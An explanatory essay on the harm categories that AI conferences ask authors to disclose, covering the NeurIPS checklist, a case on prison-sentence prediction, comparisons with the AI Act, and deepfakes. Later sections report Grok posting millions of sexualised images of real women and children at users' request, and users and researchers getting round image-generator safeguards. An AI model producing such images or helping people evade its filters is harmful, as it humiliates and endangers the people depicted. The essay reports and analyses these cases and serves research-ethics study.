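# Misuse, harm under correct operation and harm from incorrect outputs: the three categories AI researchers use to disclose possible harms

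## Where the three categories come from and what conferences now ask

Researchers who submit a paper to a major artificial intelligence (AI) conference usually have to state whether they have discussed how their work could affect society. NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), one of the largest of these conferences, asks them to consider three categories of possible harm: harm under correct operation, harm from incorrect outputs, and misuse.

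Harm under correct operation occurs when people use a system as intended and its outputs are correct by its developers' standard. For example, a program that does part of someone's work well may lead to that person losing their job. Harm from incorrect outputs occurs when people use a system as intended but it gives a wrong result. Software that scans medical records for patients who need a treatment might miss one, who then goes without it. Misuse is the use of a system for something its developers did not intend, whether maliciously or by mistake. A fraudster might use a voice generator made for audiobooks to imitate a victim's daughter on the phone, or a well-meaning teacher might grade essays with a tool built only to check spelling.

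All of this leans on the notion of intended use, the purpose and setting that the developers name for their system.

### Why a conference can demand disclosure

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, where other sciences would use journals. Authors submit a manuscript for peer review by a deadline. Other researchers, who do not know the authors' names, review it, an area chair weighs the reviews and recommends a decision, and the program chairs who run that year's conference make the final decision. Researchers' careers depend on getting papers accepted, so a conference can attach conditions to acceptance.

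In *It's Time to Do Something*, which first appeared in March 2018, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) proposed that peer reviewers require authors to discuss the negative impacts of their work as well as the positive ones they already advertised. They compared computing researchers to doctors who report a treatment's benefits but leave out its side effects. As a first test of which impacts to include, they suggested that authors address any harm relevant to their paper that the media had reported widely. They thought the community should hold it against researchers in hiring and promotion if they kept choosing projects likely to do more harm than good, but that conferences should not reject papers on those grounds.

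A conference's power is limited. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, point out that authors have finished the research by the time they submit a paper, whereas a funding body can step in before it starts. A conference that rejects a paper also cannot keep it from the public, because authors may post manuscripts online without any review, and NeurIPS does not penalise them for it.

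Some researchers also dispute that a conference should judge ethics at all. In her lecture slides *Incorporating ethical considerations directly in to the peer review process*, the linguist Emily Bender describes a 2021 paper in which Tsarapatsanis and Aletras warned of a "threat of moralism" in language research. They wanted such decisions to take academic freedom into account and, where values differ across the field, to default to the most permissive position. Bender replies that publication venues exist to judge academic quality and that ethical practice and scientific validity almost never conflict. The objection seems much stronger against rejection than against disclosure, because an author who has to add a paragraph about possible harms can still publish the work.

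### From one open question to three

In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring every submission to include an impact statement, a section on the work's possible good and bad effects on society. If a paper was very theoretical, its authors could write that the discussion did not apply. Reviewers checked whether authors had addressed these effects adequately, but the conference would not reject a paper solely because of its statement.

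The announcement already contains part of the later scheme. The organisers, quoted by Prunkl and colleagues, asked researchers to look beyond beneficial applications to "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure". Nefarious uses are deliberate misuse, and failure roughly covers harm from incorrect outputs. The sentence omits harm under correct operation, since it mentions systems that work and serve their planned purpose only as beneficial applications.

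The requirement was also very open-ended, and an earlier British experiment gave some reason to expect that authors would struggle with it. Prunkl and colleagues describe how nanoscientists applying for a grant had to list possible environmental, health and societal impacts of their projects. Most listed minor risks such as laboratory safety, and none named a future effect on society. In interviews, the applicants said that they had no guidance on how to assess impacts and felt "out of their depth".

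More specific questions came from computational linguistics, the field that builds and studies software for human language. In March 2020, its main professional body, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), adopted the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a general society for computing. The ACL's North American chapter, NAACL, then set up an ethics committee for its 2021 conference, chaired by Karën Fort and Bender. In their report, NAACL (2021), the chairs write that they began work in September 2020 and mainly wanted to help authors and reviewers get better at this kind of reasoning.

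They gave reviewers a list of questions. Three of these, which Bender reproduces, concerned harm and applied to papers whose subject went beyond language itself. Reviewers had to check whether the authors had addressed harms from a technology "being used as intended and functioning correctly", harms from a technology being used as intended but giving incorrect results, and harms from potential misuse. Other questions concerned how people would actually deploy the technology, whether the task in the experiment matched that deployment, and whether the harms would fall mostly on people who were already vulnerable.

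ACL's *Ethics FAQ* (2021), a companion guide for authors, takes most of its text from NAACL's and has the same division under the headings "intended use", "failure modes" and "misuse potential". Under "intended use", authors say who benefits and who might be harmed if the technology works as intended. Under "misuse potential", they also consider what regulators should know.

The NAACL questions appear to be the first document to list all three categories together. Hecht and colleagues had divided impacts only into positive and negative, and NeurIPS had named two of the three in passing. Bender came close in a December 2020 talk, *Societal impacts of NLP* (Bender, 2020), telling students to ask about use cases and failure modes. But the talk's own typology sorted risks by who bears them: people who chose to use a system, people who had no choice, and people affected by others' use. The slides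 link to the NAACL guide, so the guide was already online by then. An older source for the same three categories may exist, but none of these documents cites one.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced its impact statement requirement, which had lasted a single year, with a checklist (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, *AI Ethics Statements*). *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, a blog post by the program chairs (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021), explains that authors had asked for more guidance and more freedom over where to discuss impacts. The chairs dropped the compulsory section and required authors to answer a list of questions on research practice. They put these questions in the paper template, hoping that authors would see them early. The change also worked against disclosure in one way, because any discussion of harm now counted towards the page limit and the old section had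 been exempt, although the chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine to make room.

The chairs acknowledged taking inspiration "(and in some cases, exact wording)" from other documents, including the NAACL questions, but did not mark which phrases came from which document. The NeurIPS guidance on harm matches NAACL's so closely that NeurIPS almost certainly borrowed from it. NeurIPS made one substantive addition, a parenthesis specifying that misuse may be "intentional or unintentional". Without those words, many readers would think only of deliberate misuse by people such as criminals and propagandists.

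The borrowing also changed who answers the questions and how. Reviewers at NAACL answered three separate questions and then decided whether a paper needed a closer look. NeurIPS instead asks authors one question about societal impact and lists the three kinds of harm in the guidance beneath it. An author who has discussed only misuse can truthfully answer "yes", so the answer doesn't show which categories the author considered.

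ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing service that ACL conferences share, brought the wording back from NeurIPS to linguistics. Its editors say that its *Responsible NLP Research checklist* (NLP stands for natural language processing) is largely based on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist. It has the same three cases, including the parenthesis about unintentional misuse, but the editors extended them to benefits as well as harms and put them under the heading of dual use. That term normally means that the same research or tool can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, so it is an odd label for harm from a wrong result. Other conferences in the field copied NAACL more directly. ACL's *Ethics Review Questions* (2021) thank Bender and Fort for the earlier draft, and the European chapter's 2023 conference used the same questions in EACL's *Ethics Review Questions* (2023).

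### What NeurIPS asks in 2026

The current rule is item 10 of the NeurIPS checklist, "Broader impacts", which authors answer with yes, no or N/A ("not applicable" or "not available"). The program chairs reject a paper without review if the checklist is missing, but NeurIPS tells authors that answering "no" or "N/A" is generally not a ground for rejection. It tells reviewers to treat the checklist as one factor among several and to reward candour about harm. Item 10 has no warning against answering "no", unlike a few other items. For example, NeurIPS warns authors that reviewers will not take it well if they answer "no" on whether their abstract matches their results.

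The NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors and reviewers does not require a separate section on negative impacts. Authors can discuss them wherever they choose, such as in the introduction or conclusion, as long as the main text stays within the page limit.

The conference has published two slightly different versions of item 10. In the Paper Checklist Guidelines on its website, as of April 2026, NeurIPS asks whether authors discussed potential negative impacts, "if appropriate for the scope and focus" of the paper. In the LaTeX template, the file that authors fill in and submit, NeurIPS (2026) asks whether the paper discusses both positive and negative impacts. For a paper that described only harms, the answer would be "yes" on the website and "no" in the template. The template also calls for a justification of one or two sentences after every answer, which is optional on the web page. The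 template probably matters more in practice, because NeurIPS publishes the completed version with the paper.

Both versions contain the same sentence on the three kinds of harm, and in both NeurIPS asks authors only to "consider" them. Under both versions, authors of foundational research, which is not tied to a particular application (a theorem or a general training method, for example), need to point out a harmful application only if there is a "direct path" to it.

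Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods for predicting the time until an event such as a death, using 49 datasets, some of them clinical, in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*. They answered item 10 with "N/A" and explained that a benchmark analysis of this kind has no obvious or direct links to potential harms. In the template, "N/A" means that the work has no societal impact at all. Their explanation addresses only harm, and a better way to choose between such methods could plausibly do some good in medicine.

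### What other rules cover

Item 10 is easy to confuse with several other requirements. The most similar is item 2, on limitations, where authors state the conditions under which their method may not work. One of NeurIPS's examples of a limitation is a face recognition system that does badly in poor light. If a shop's security staff stop the wrong customer because of such an error, the customer has suffered harm from an incorrect output. Authors can describe the limitation in full without mentioning that harm. Limitations sections also have no natural place for harm under correct operation, where nothing goes wrong technically.

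Approval of research on human subjects is also a separate matter. At many universities, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve a study before researchers recruit anyone, and item 15 of the checklist covers that approval and the risks to participants. These boards protect the people researchers study. Bender notes that people affected by a finished language system often do not meet the definition of a human subject, and that much research in the field never goes before a board. ACL Rolling Review therefore warns authors that a board's approval does not excuse them from discussing societal impact.

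Authors confirm under item 9 that they have followed the NeurIPS Code of Ethics. Much of the code also consists of requests for disclosure or reflection, but parts of it are prohibitions. NeurIPS does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, or work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity. Describing the harm frankly in the paper does not exempt an author from either rule.

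A reviewer or area chair who suspects a violation of the code can also raise an ethics flag, which is a request for specialists to examine the submission for ethical problems. The specialists write comments, which the authors can answer and the ordinary reviewers take into account. Under the NeurIPS handbook, only the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, and they can do so only in extreme cases, whatever the paper's scientific quality. In 2021, NAACL gave its committee somewhat more power. Members could recommend accepting a paper on condition that the authors fixed a stated problem, and the conference dropped any paper that still failed the condition when the final version was due.

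## How a possible harm is sorted into one of the three categories

Researchers can sort most possible harms by asking whether people are using the system as its developers intended and whether its output is correct. There are four possible combinations of answers.

| | Correct output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended use** | Harm under correct operation. A program does a clerk's work well and the clerk loses the job. | Harm from incorrect outputs. Software that scans medical records misses a patient who needs treatment. |
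| **Any other use** | Misuse. A fraudster clones a voice convincingly with an audiobook tool. | Misuse. A vigilante hunts for a thief with an app for sorting family photos, and it picks out the wrong person. |

The four cells have only three names because misuse covers the whole bottom row. A wrong output during misuse has no category of its own and is easy to overlook. Suppose the developers of the photo app write that people could misuse it to identify strangers. Most readers will picture a stranger whom the app identifies correctly. If the app misidentifies the stranger, the person in danger is someone who was never in the photograph. The NeurIPS wording allows authors to discuss both victims but doesn't prompt them to.

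The word "correct" is also ambiguous in the bottom row. If a teacher grades essays with a spelling tool, the tool may be right about every spelling and the grade may still be a bad one. The output is correct for the developers' intended task but wrong for the teacher's. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) lists this problem as "use-case bias", in which even an accurate model can become unsafe when people take it out of context or rely on it for decisions its designers never meant it to support.

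Both questions apply to each harm separately, not to a whole system. The same face recognition software can cause harms in all three categories: it can lead police to arrest the wrong man, help them follow a correctly identified man to a political meeting, and let an officer look up an ex-girlfriend.

### Two tests and the remedies they point to

Authors mostly write about harms that have not happened yet, so they have no output to inspect. It is easier to imagine the harm and ask whether it would remain if the system were perfectly accurate, or if everyone used it as intended.

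A harm is classed as harm from incorrect outputs if perfect accuracy would prevent it, and as misuse if using the system as intended would prevent it. If the harm would still occur with both perfect accuracy and intended use, it is harm under correct operation. If either one alone would prevent the harm, as with the vigilante's mistake, it belongs in the bottom right-hand cell.

What seems to be a single harm is sometimes two. Perfect accuracy would end mistaken arrests caused by face recognition, but police could still track the people it recognises. An author who writes about "harm to people whom the police scan" has to separate these two harms before either test gives a clear answer.

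The main reason to sort harms is that the categories call for different remedies. Better accuracy reduces harm from incorrect outputs but can increase the other two kinds. Bender notes that systems trained on prestigious varieties of a language harm speakers of stigmatised varieties by working less well for them, but that better coverage of those varieties also enables more surveillance. For example, if developers fix a speech recogniser that captions a minority dialect poorly, an agency that listens to phone calls can follow those speakers' calls too. That surveillance is harm under correct operation if the developers built the recogniser for such agencies, and misuse if they built it for captions.

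Restrictions on who may use a system, and for what, help prevent misuse, and the conference guidance tends to favour them. Three of the five examples of mitigation that NeurIPS gives under item 10 concern misuse or attacks: releasing a model only under controlled access, publishing defences along with attacks, and monitoring for misuse. Under item 11, NeurIPS also asks authors who release models with a high risk of misuse what safeguards they have in place. It has no equivalent item for harm under correct operation.

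Such a safeguard would do little there anyway, because the customer causes the harm while following the instructions. The other options are to change the system's purpose, limit where people deploy it, compensate the people it harms, or not build it. Researchers can usually only change the purpose or decide not to build the system.

### One paper through all four cells

*Charge-Based Prison Term Prediction with Deep Gating Network* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2019) presented a system that predicts prison sentences, and the paper later set off a published dispute. The system takes the prosecutors' description of a case and a list of charges, and predicts a prison term in months for each charge. The researchers trained and tested it on 238,749 criminal cases from the published records of China's Supreme People's Court. They recommended using it as one more anonymous checker in the "Review Phase",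 when other judges check a presiding judge's decision.

They judged each prediction by how close it came to the court's actual sentence. The system predicted the exact number of months for 8.92% of charges and came within 20% for 42.61%. For a five-year sentence, within 20% means between four and six years. The system did better than the four other models they adapted for the task, but more than half of its predictions were off by more than 20%.

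In the first case, the system is used as intended and its output is correct. A judge reviews a nine-year sentence, the system also predicts nine years, and the judge approves the sentence. If courts have punished some group more harshly than others for the same conduct, that sentence may be unjust, and the system has helped to confirm it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn past discrimination. More accuracy would not help, because a system that predicted past sentences perfectly would also reproduce the discrimination in them.

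*Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (Leins, Lau and Baldwin, 2020) goes further. It asks how much weight judges should give such a system, and considers it arguable that courts should not use algorithms at all for decisions about human freedom. That objection also holds under both tests.

Harm from incorrect outputs is easier to find, because Chen and colleagues went through 100 examples to see where the system failed. The system receives only the accusation, which may not mention that a defendant reoffended soon after an earlier crime, a fact that calls for a heavier sentence. It also does badly in rare circumstances, such as when someone injures an attacker by going too far in self-defence. That person should get a lighter sentence, but the training data contains few such cases. If the presiding judge has rightly given a short term and the system predicts a long one, the reviewers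 may lengthen the sentence.

Suppose the presiding judge consults the system before passing sentence, which is not the use the researchers recommended. If the prediction matches the sentence the judge would have given anyway, the defendant serves the same time but loses the judge's own consideration of the case.

A wrong prediction does more damage under this misuse than it would at the review, because the reviewing judges put the case through the same system, get the same mistaken number, and take it for independent agreement. The misuse therefore disables the second check, which was the main protection in the intended use.

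Leins and colleagues conclude that the problem in this case lies mainly in the system's "primary use" rather than in dual use or misuse. This corresponds to the top row of the table. An author who considered only harm caused by bad actors would miss most of their concerns.

### Where the two questions are hard to answer

The answer to the first question depends on what the developers say they intended. ACL Rolling Review asks authors to specify an intended use for the data and software they create, which gives readers a stated use to check against. But developers can benefit from how they word it, because if they describe the intended use narrowly enough, almost any harm counts as someone else's misuse. When developers build a tool for abuse, the harm it does counts as harm under correct operation.

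*Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) describes a recruitment system in which the provider's statement of intended use served both to promote human oversight and to defer responsibility. Recruiters had to double-check the system's output, which made automation bias more likely. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

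The prison-term system has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues warn against judges becoming too dependent on it. If the reviewing judges approve whatever it confirms, that could be classed as misuse, since a checker should not replace their judgement. It could also be classed as harm under correct operation, since busy people predictably rely on a checker. The second reading seems fairer, because the judges are doing roughly what the developers asked of them.

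Intended use is also hard to determine for general-purpose assistants, because their developers intend such a wide range of uses that often only the terms of service exclude anything. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives a hypothetical example under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with its Copilot assistant, but someone at a company screens CVs with it anyway. The company has then changed the system's intended purpose, so what looks like misuse from Microsoft's side becomes the company's own intended use. Because the new purpose is high-risk, the law treats the company as the provider of a high-risk system.

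The second question needs a standard of correctness, and the developers supply that too. Chen and colleagues chose past sentences. If they had somehow measured predictions against just sentences, the nine-year prediction would have been an error, and the harm would have moved from the top left cell to the top right without any change for the defendant. (Software that faithfully computes a mistaken rule raises the same difficulty.)

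The AI Act suggests another standard, since it defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose (European Commission, *Article 3*). Chen and colleagues hoped that prison-term prediction would improve fairness as well as efficiency. If fairness is part of the purpose, a system that accurately predicts biased sentences still performs badly. Sorting by the developers' own standard does have the advantage of discouraging authors from treating an injustice as a technical error that the next model will fix.

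"Unintentional misuse" is also unclear, because "unintentional" could describe either the use or the harm. The teacher with the spelling tool uses it on purpose but means no harm. A nurse might use a diagnostic tool on a child without knowing that its developers intended it only for adults. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) defines misuse for developers as either intentional and malicious or unintentional and accidental. The nurse's use fits the second description, but the teacher's fits neither.

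*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI systems, classifies by harm instead. It counts harm from people who "unknowingly misuse" a system, or operate it outside its intended scope, as unintentional, and notes that the debate about openness often overlooks such cases in favour of malicious ones. It seems simplest to count every use that the developers did not intend as misuse, whatever the user knew or wanted. That covers both the teacher and the nurse, and authors don't have to guess at anyone's motives. Misuse still requires a person who departs from the intended use, so an AI agent that exceeds the task its user gave it belongs under harm from incorrect outputs.

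The nurse's case also shows that a single restriction in the manual can change the category. A missed diagnosis in a child is misuse if the manual restricts the tool to adults, but harm from an incorrect output if the manual does not mention age.

The "dual use" heading in ACL Rolling Review's checklist does not help authors sort harms. The checklist refers them to Leins and colleagues for examples of risks, but that paper defines dual use as a system developed for one purpose that can serve another, which covers only misuse. The editors don't explain the heading, but they probably meant good and bad effects, since they ask about both. An author who can't think of a malicious use might stop reading the sentence at "dual use".

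### Harms outside the scheme

Both questions assume that somebody is using a system, so harms that occur earlier fit none of the three categories. Bender notes that labelling training data often involves exploitative labour practices. Training a large model also consumes energy, even if nobody ever uses the result. The prison-term dataset puts defendants at risk even if no court ever runs the system. Leins and colleagues point out that it omits defendants' first names but keeps surnames and other details that could identify them. A conviction could also stay in the data after a court annuls it.

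Conferences ask about some of these harms separately. In 2023, for example, ACL's European chapter asked whether authors had described how they paid annotators fairly and respected participants' privacy, and it told reviewers that its list was not exhaustive. ACL Rolling Review includes environmental impact among the risks that authors might discuss. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) separates harms that result directly from AI outputs or the actions of AI agents from indirect harms, such as those from acquiring and using the resources that AI needs.

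Harms that many systems cause together are harder to categorize. If one employer's CV filter ranks an applicant low, correctly by its developers' standard, the applicant can apply elsewhere. But the applicant may find no work at all if every employer buys the same filter. This harm can occur even if the filter is perfectly accurate and everyone uses it as intended, so it is formally harm under correct operation. However, an author who considers one employer at a time will see only a small harm, and no single employer can prevent the larger harm.

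There is some evidence that companies leave out society-wide harms even where the law makes them disclose risks. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings that the companies involved made to the US securities regulator before and after each one. The companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, compared with 2% of "social system harms", which include damage to the information ecosystem and concentration of power. In one incident that no filing covered, independent news outlets in Turkey lost 60–80% of their traffic after Google changed its search algorithms.

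This only partly applies to research papers. Companies write these filings for investors and may have no reason to mention a harm that costs them nothing. The social category also includes disinformation, much of which is misuse, so the gap does not correspond exactly to harm under correct operation.

### How other classifications divide the same harms

The AI Act uses only the first of the two questions, whether people use the system as intended. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers of high-risk systems must assess risks to health, safety and fundamental rights both when the system is used for its intended purpose and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This duty applies whether or not the output is correct.

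The Act adds a distinction based on how predictable the misuse is. Foreseeable misuse departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. If the prison-term system came under the Act, a judge who relied on it when passing sentence would be a good example, since its developers themselves worried about over-dependence. The Act also makes it harder for providers to limit their responsibility by stating a narrow purpose. What they write in sales materials counts towards the intended purpose, and under an explanatory note to the law, on the European Commission's *Recital 65* page, they should cover uses outside their instructions that follow from "readily predictable human behaviour". However, the duty extends only to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information.

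The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both ordinary unreliability and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Neither of the other classifications has a heading for loss of control. Systemic risks, such as disruption of labour markets, result from widespread deployment across society and the economy. This category therefore fits harms from many systems together better than the conference scheme does. (The AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models.) But the malicious use category covers only malice, so the case of the teacher with the spelling tool has no obvious place in the report's classification.

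Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, started from the then-usual division of risks into misuse and accidents. They define misuse as unethical use, most clearly with malicious motives, and accidents as harms from systems that behave in unintended ways. They added a third perspective, structure, which concerns how technology changes people's environment and incentives. They illustrate it with the railways before the First World War. On one prominent but contested account, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, which helped to cause the war even though the trains ran as intended.

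The table places five harms in each classification. It does not account for limits of scope, such as the Act's restriction of these duties to high-risk systems and the experts' focus on general-purpose AI.

| Harm | Conference categories | AI Act | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Zwetsloot and Dafoe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster clones a voice | Misuse | Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Malicious use | Misuse |
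| A teacher grades essays with a spelling tool | Misuse | Reasonably foreseeable misuse | No clear place | No clear place |
| Medical software misses a patient | Harm from incorrect outputs | Risk under intended purpose | Malfunction | Accident |
| Police track protesters with a system that the vendor sold them for it | Harm under correct operation | Risk under intended purpose | No clear place | Misuse, if the tracking is unethical |
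| Software that works well displaces many workers | Harm under correct operation | Mostly outside | Systemic risk | Structure |

The schemes differ most on the police example, because NeurIPS asks authors to compare a use with its intended purpose, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether the use is ethical. Under their test, a bad purpose counts directly against a use, but people have to agree on what is unethical before they can sort anything. The older division between accident and misuse is also hard to apply when blame is unclear. Under the forum post *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter places negligent but unintended harm somewhere between the two. The NeurIPS categories avoid this problem because an author can answer both questions without deciding who was at fault.

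One drawback of the two questions is that they cover only the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cuts to their unit. An author who asked the two questions would classify the death as harm from incorrect outputs, because the car should have braked and did not.

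## Misuse: the case of deepfakes

Deepfakes are realistic AI-generated images, videos or recordings that show a real person doing or saying something they never did or said. Abusers use them for sexual humiliation, fraud and disinformation. Researchers who publish a better way to generate images rarely intend any of this, so the harm counts as misuse of their work. Several other people have to act before anyone is harmed, and at each step someone else could stop or slow them.

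| Step | Who acts | What could stop or slow it |
|---|---|---|
| A paper improves image, video or voice generation | Researchers | Dropping the project, or removing sexual material from the training data |
| The code or the model becomes available | The developer | Keeping the model on the developer's own servers |
| Someone adapts it to a particular person | A hobbyist with photographs or recordings of the victim | Hosting sites that refuse models of real people |
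| A service makes this easy | The company behind an app or chatbot | Filters on requests, legal bans, pressure from app stores and payment firms |
| Someone makes a deepfake | A user | Account bans and criminal law |
| The deepfake spreads | Social media users and advertisers | Removal by the platform, identity checks on advertisers |

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) identifies eleven kinds of technology that help people make, find or profit from sexual deepfakes, including search engines and advertising platforms. When Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018, many of the forum's more than 90,000 subscribers moved to a dedicated website.

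### From a general method to a particular victim

Before 2022, making a convincing fake took time or technical skill. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe two releases from that year that had very different outcomes. In April, OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 but kept it on its own servers. The company filtered sexual images out of the training data and blocked explicit requests and celebrities' names. Researchers later got some sexual images past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make intimate images of particular people.

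In August, Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.0. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run and change the model on their own computer. The release included a licence, a user agreement and a sexual image filter that users could switch off. The training data came from the web and contained pornography, including images of child sexual abuse.

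Early abusers mostly made images of celebrities. In September 2022, a technique called DreamBooth let users teach a model a new face from three to five photographs, so anyone with a few pictures online became a potential victim.

Most people who adapt a model to a face now seem to use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). An image generator contains large matrices of weights, and ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new examples) changes all of them. LoRA leaves a matrix W unchanged and learns a correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so that the model uses W + BA. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it contains a million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain only 16,000. Training takes much less memory, and users can share the correction as a small file.

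Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, measured how common such adaptations had become by the end of 2024. They collected data on every model variant that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and found 34,439. An initial check showed that variants with this tag almost always aimed at photorealistic images of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them 14,908,183 times. (The paper's introduction says "more than 15 million", but the table gives the lower figure.)

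Of these variants, 27,549 (80%) had the tag "LoRA". Some uploaders reported using as few as 20 photographs, and one tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes. Researchers introduced LoRA in 2021 for large language models, which produce text, so they could hardly have named this use. LoRA falls between the checklist's two examples: image generators, where deepfakes are a harm worth mentioning, and generic optimisers, where they are not.

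Hawkins and colleagues also hand-labelled 15,349 variants of two popular model families on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 depicted real people, 96% of them women. Some of these people were hardly famous. One "Celebrity" variant depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The study counts tools and downloads, so it doesn't measure how many abusive images exist. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, and could not see variants that people kept private. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants were tagged "sexy", and 77 were tagged "nude". However, Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to omit such tags. The figures leave little doubt that it had become easy to make pictures of a chosen woman. How often users made sexual ones is unknown, though the 96% suggests they did so often.

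### Grok

Users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, could make deepfakes without access to a model's weights or any fine-tuning. They could reply to a stranger's photograph on the social network X and ask Grok to undress the person in it, and Grok's account would post the result publicly.

Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December 2025, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports two estimates of how many were sexual. For its own estimate, *The New York Times* ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. It conservatively estimated that Grok had posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women, 41% of the total.

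The other estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That proportion implies about three million sexualised images among the 4.6 million from the period. The group counted men and children as well as women, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear, which probably explains much of the gap between the estimates. Neither team could tell which people had consented.

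The best-known number from this episode, 23,000 sexualised images of children, is an estimate. The Center found 101 such images in its sample and extrapolated. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, before any mistakes in judging age or content. Even the low end is appalling, but *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) wrongly presents the estimate as a minimum, stating that there were "at least" that many images.

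X and xAI argued that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) (PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses). The companies told the commissioner that they never intended Grok to make such images, that their terms prohibited pornographic depictions of people, and that "adversarial users" had got round the safeguards with innocent-looking words.

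The commissioner rejected this in June 2026, because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and made money from it. He found that both companies had broken the law by using people's images without valid consent and for a purpose that a reasonable person would consider inappropriate. He also faulted their risk assessments. xAI had foreseen that individual bad actors might make sexual images for blackmail, and rated the risk as low. It had not considered that large numbers of ordinary users would make such images, and it had not separately assessed the Grok account that posts in public, where most of the trouble occurred.

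The companies' account is also incomplete. Many of the requests that Conger and colleagues describe plainly asked Grok to put a woman in a bikini. X announced only in mid-January that it would "no longer allow" edits of real people in revealing clothing, which implies that it had allowed them before. xAI had also deliberately enabled Grok to make sexual videos, as Kamachee and colleagues note. Some of the images were therefore arguably within the permitted use. If so, the humiliation of women whom strangers had edited into bikinis was harm under correct operation, and only the images that broke the rules were misuse.

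Other regulators have moved more slowly. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a case in January 2026 and had reached no provisional finding by 14 October, when it last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). It has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. In the European Union, X must assess the risks of its service every year, and Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports so far assessed Grok as a risk. As of early December 2026, the European Commission had not decided its case.

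### Fraud and disinformation

Voice-cloning fraud is much harder to count than deepfake images on a public website. The fraud depends on the victim believing the voice is real, and police or bank records may show the loss without showing that the voice was fake.

The closest recent figures cover scam advertisements in general. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) states that millions of these advertisements on Facebook and Instagram produced billions of impressions in the EU. Some used AI to impersonate public figures and make them appear to have grown rich from an investment. The Commission doesn't give the money lost or what share of the advertisements used AI, so these numbers set only a very loose upper limit on deepfake fraud.

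Meta can still contest the finding. If the finding stands, it will be an example of disclosure failing to reduce harm. Unlike X, which left Grok out of its reports, Meta identified the risk of scam advertisements in its first four annual reports. According to the Commission, Meta did too little about the risk, which stayed largely unchanged.

In its code of ethics, NeurIPS asks researchers to say whether people could use their approach for theft, fraud or harassment, or for disinformation, such as impersonating public figures to influence politics. For voice cloning, researchers would have to answer yes to nearly all of these.

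### Intentional and unintentional misuse

The misuse described so far has all been intentional. A teenager who uses an image generator to turn a classmate's photographs into a nude picture of her knows what he is doing, even if he thinks of it as a joke.

Misuse can also be unintentional. Suppose a research group releases a model that sharpens blurry photographs and intends it for restoring family albums. A police officer uses it on a frame from a security camera and circulates the result as a picture of the suspect, not knowing that the model invents plausible details to fill in what is missing. The face looks sharp but doesn't match anyone in the original frame, and it may resemble an innocent man who lives nearby.

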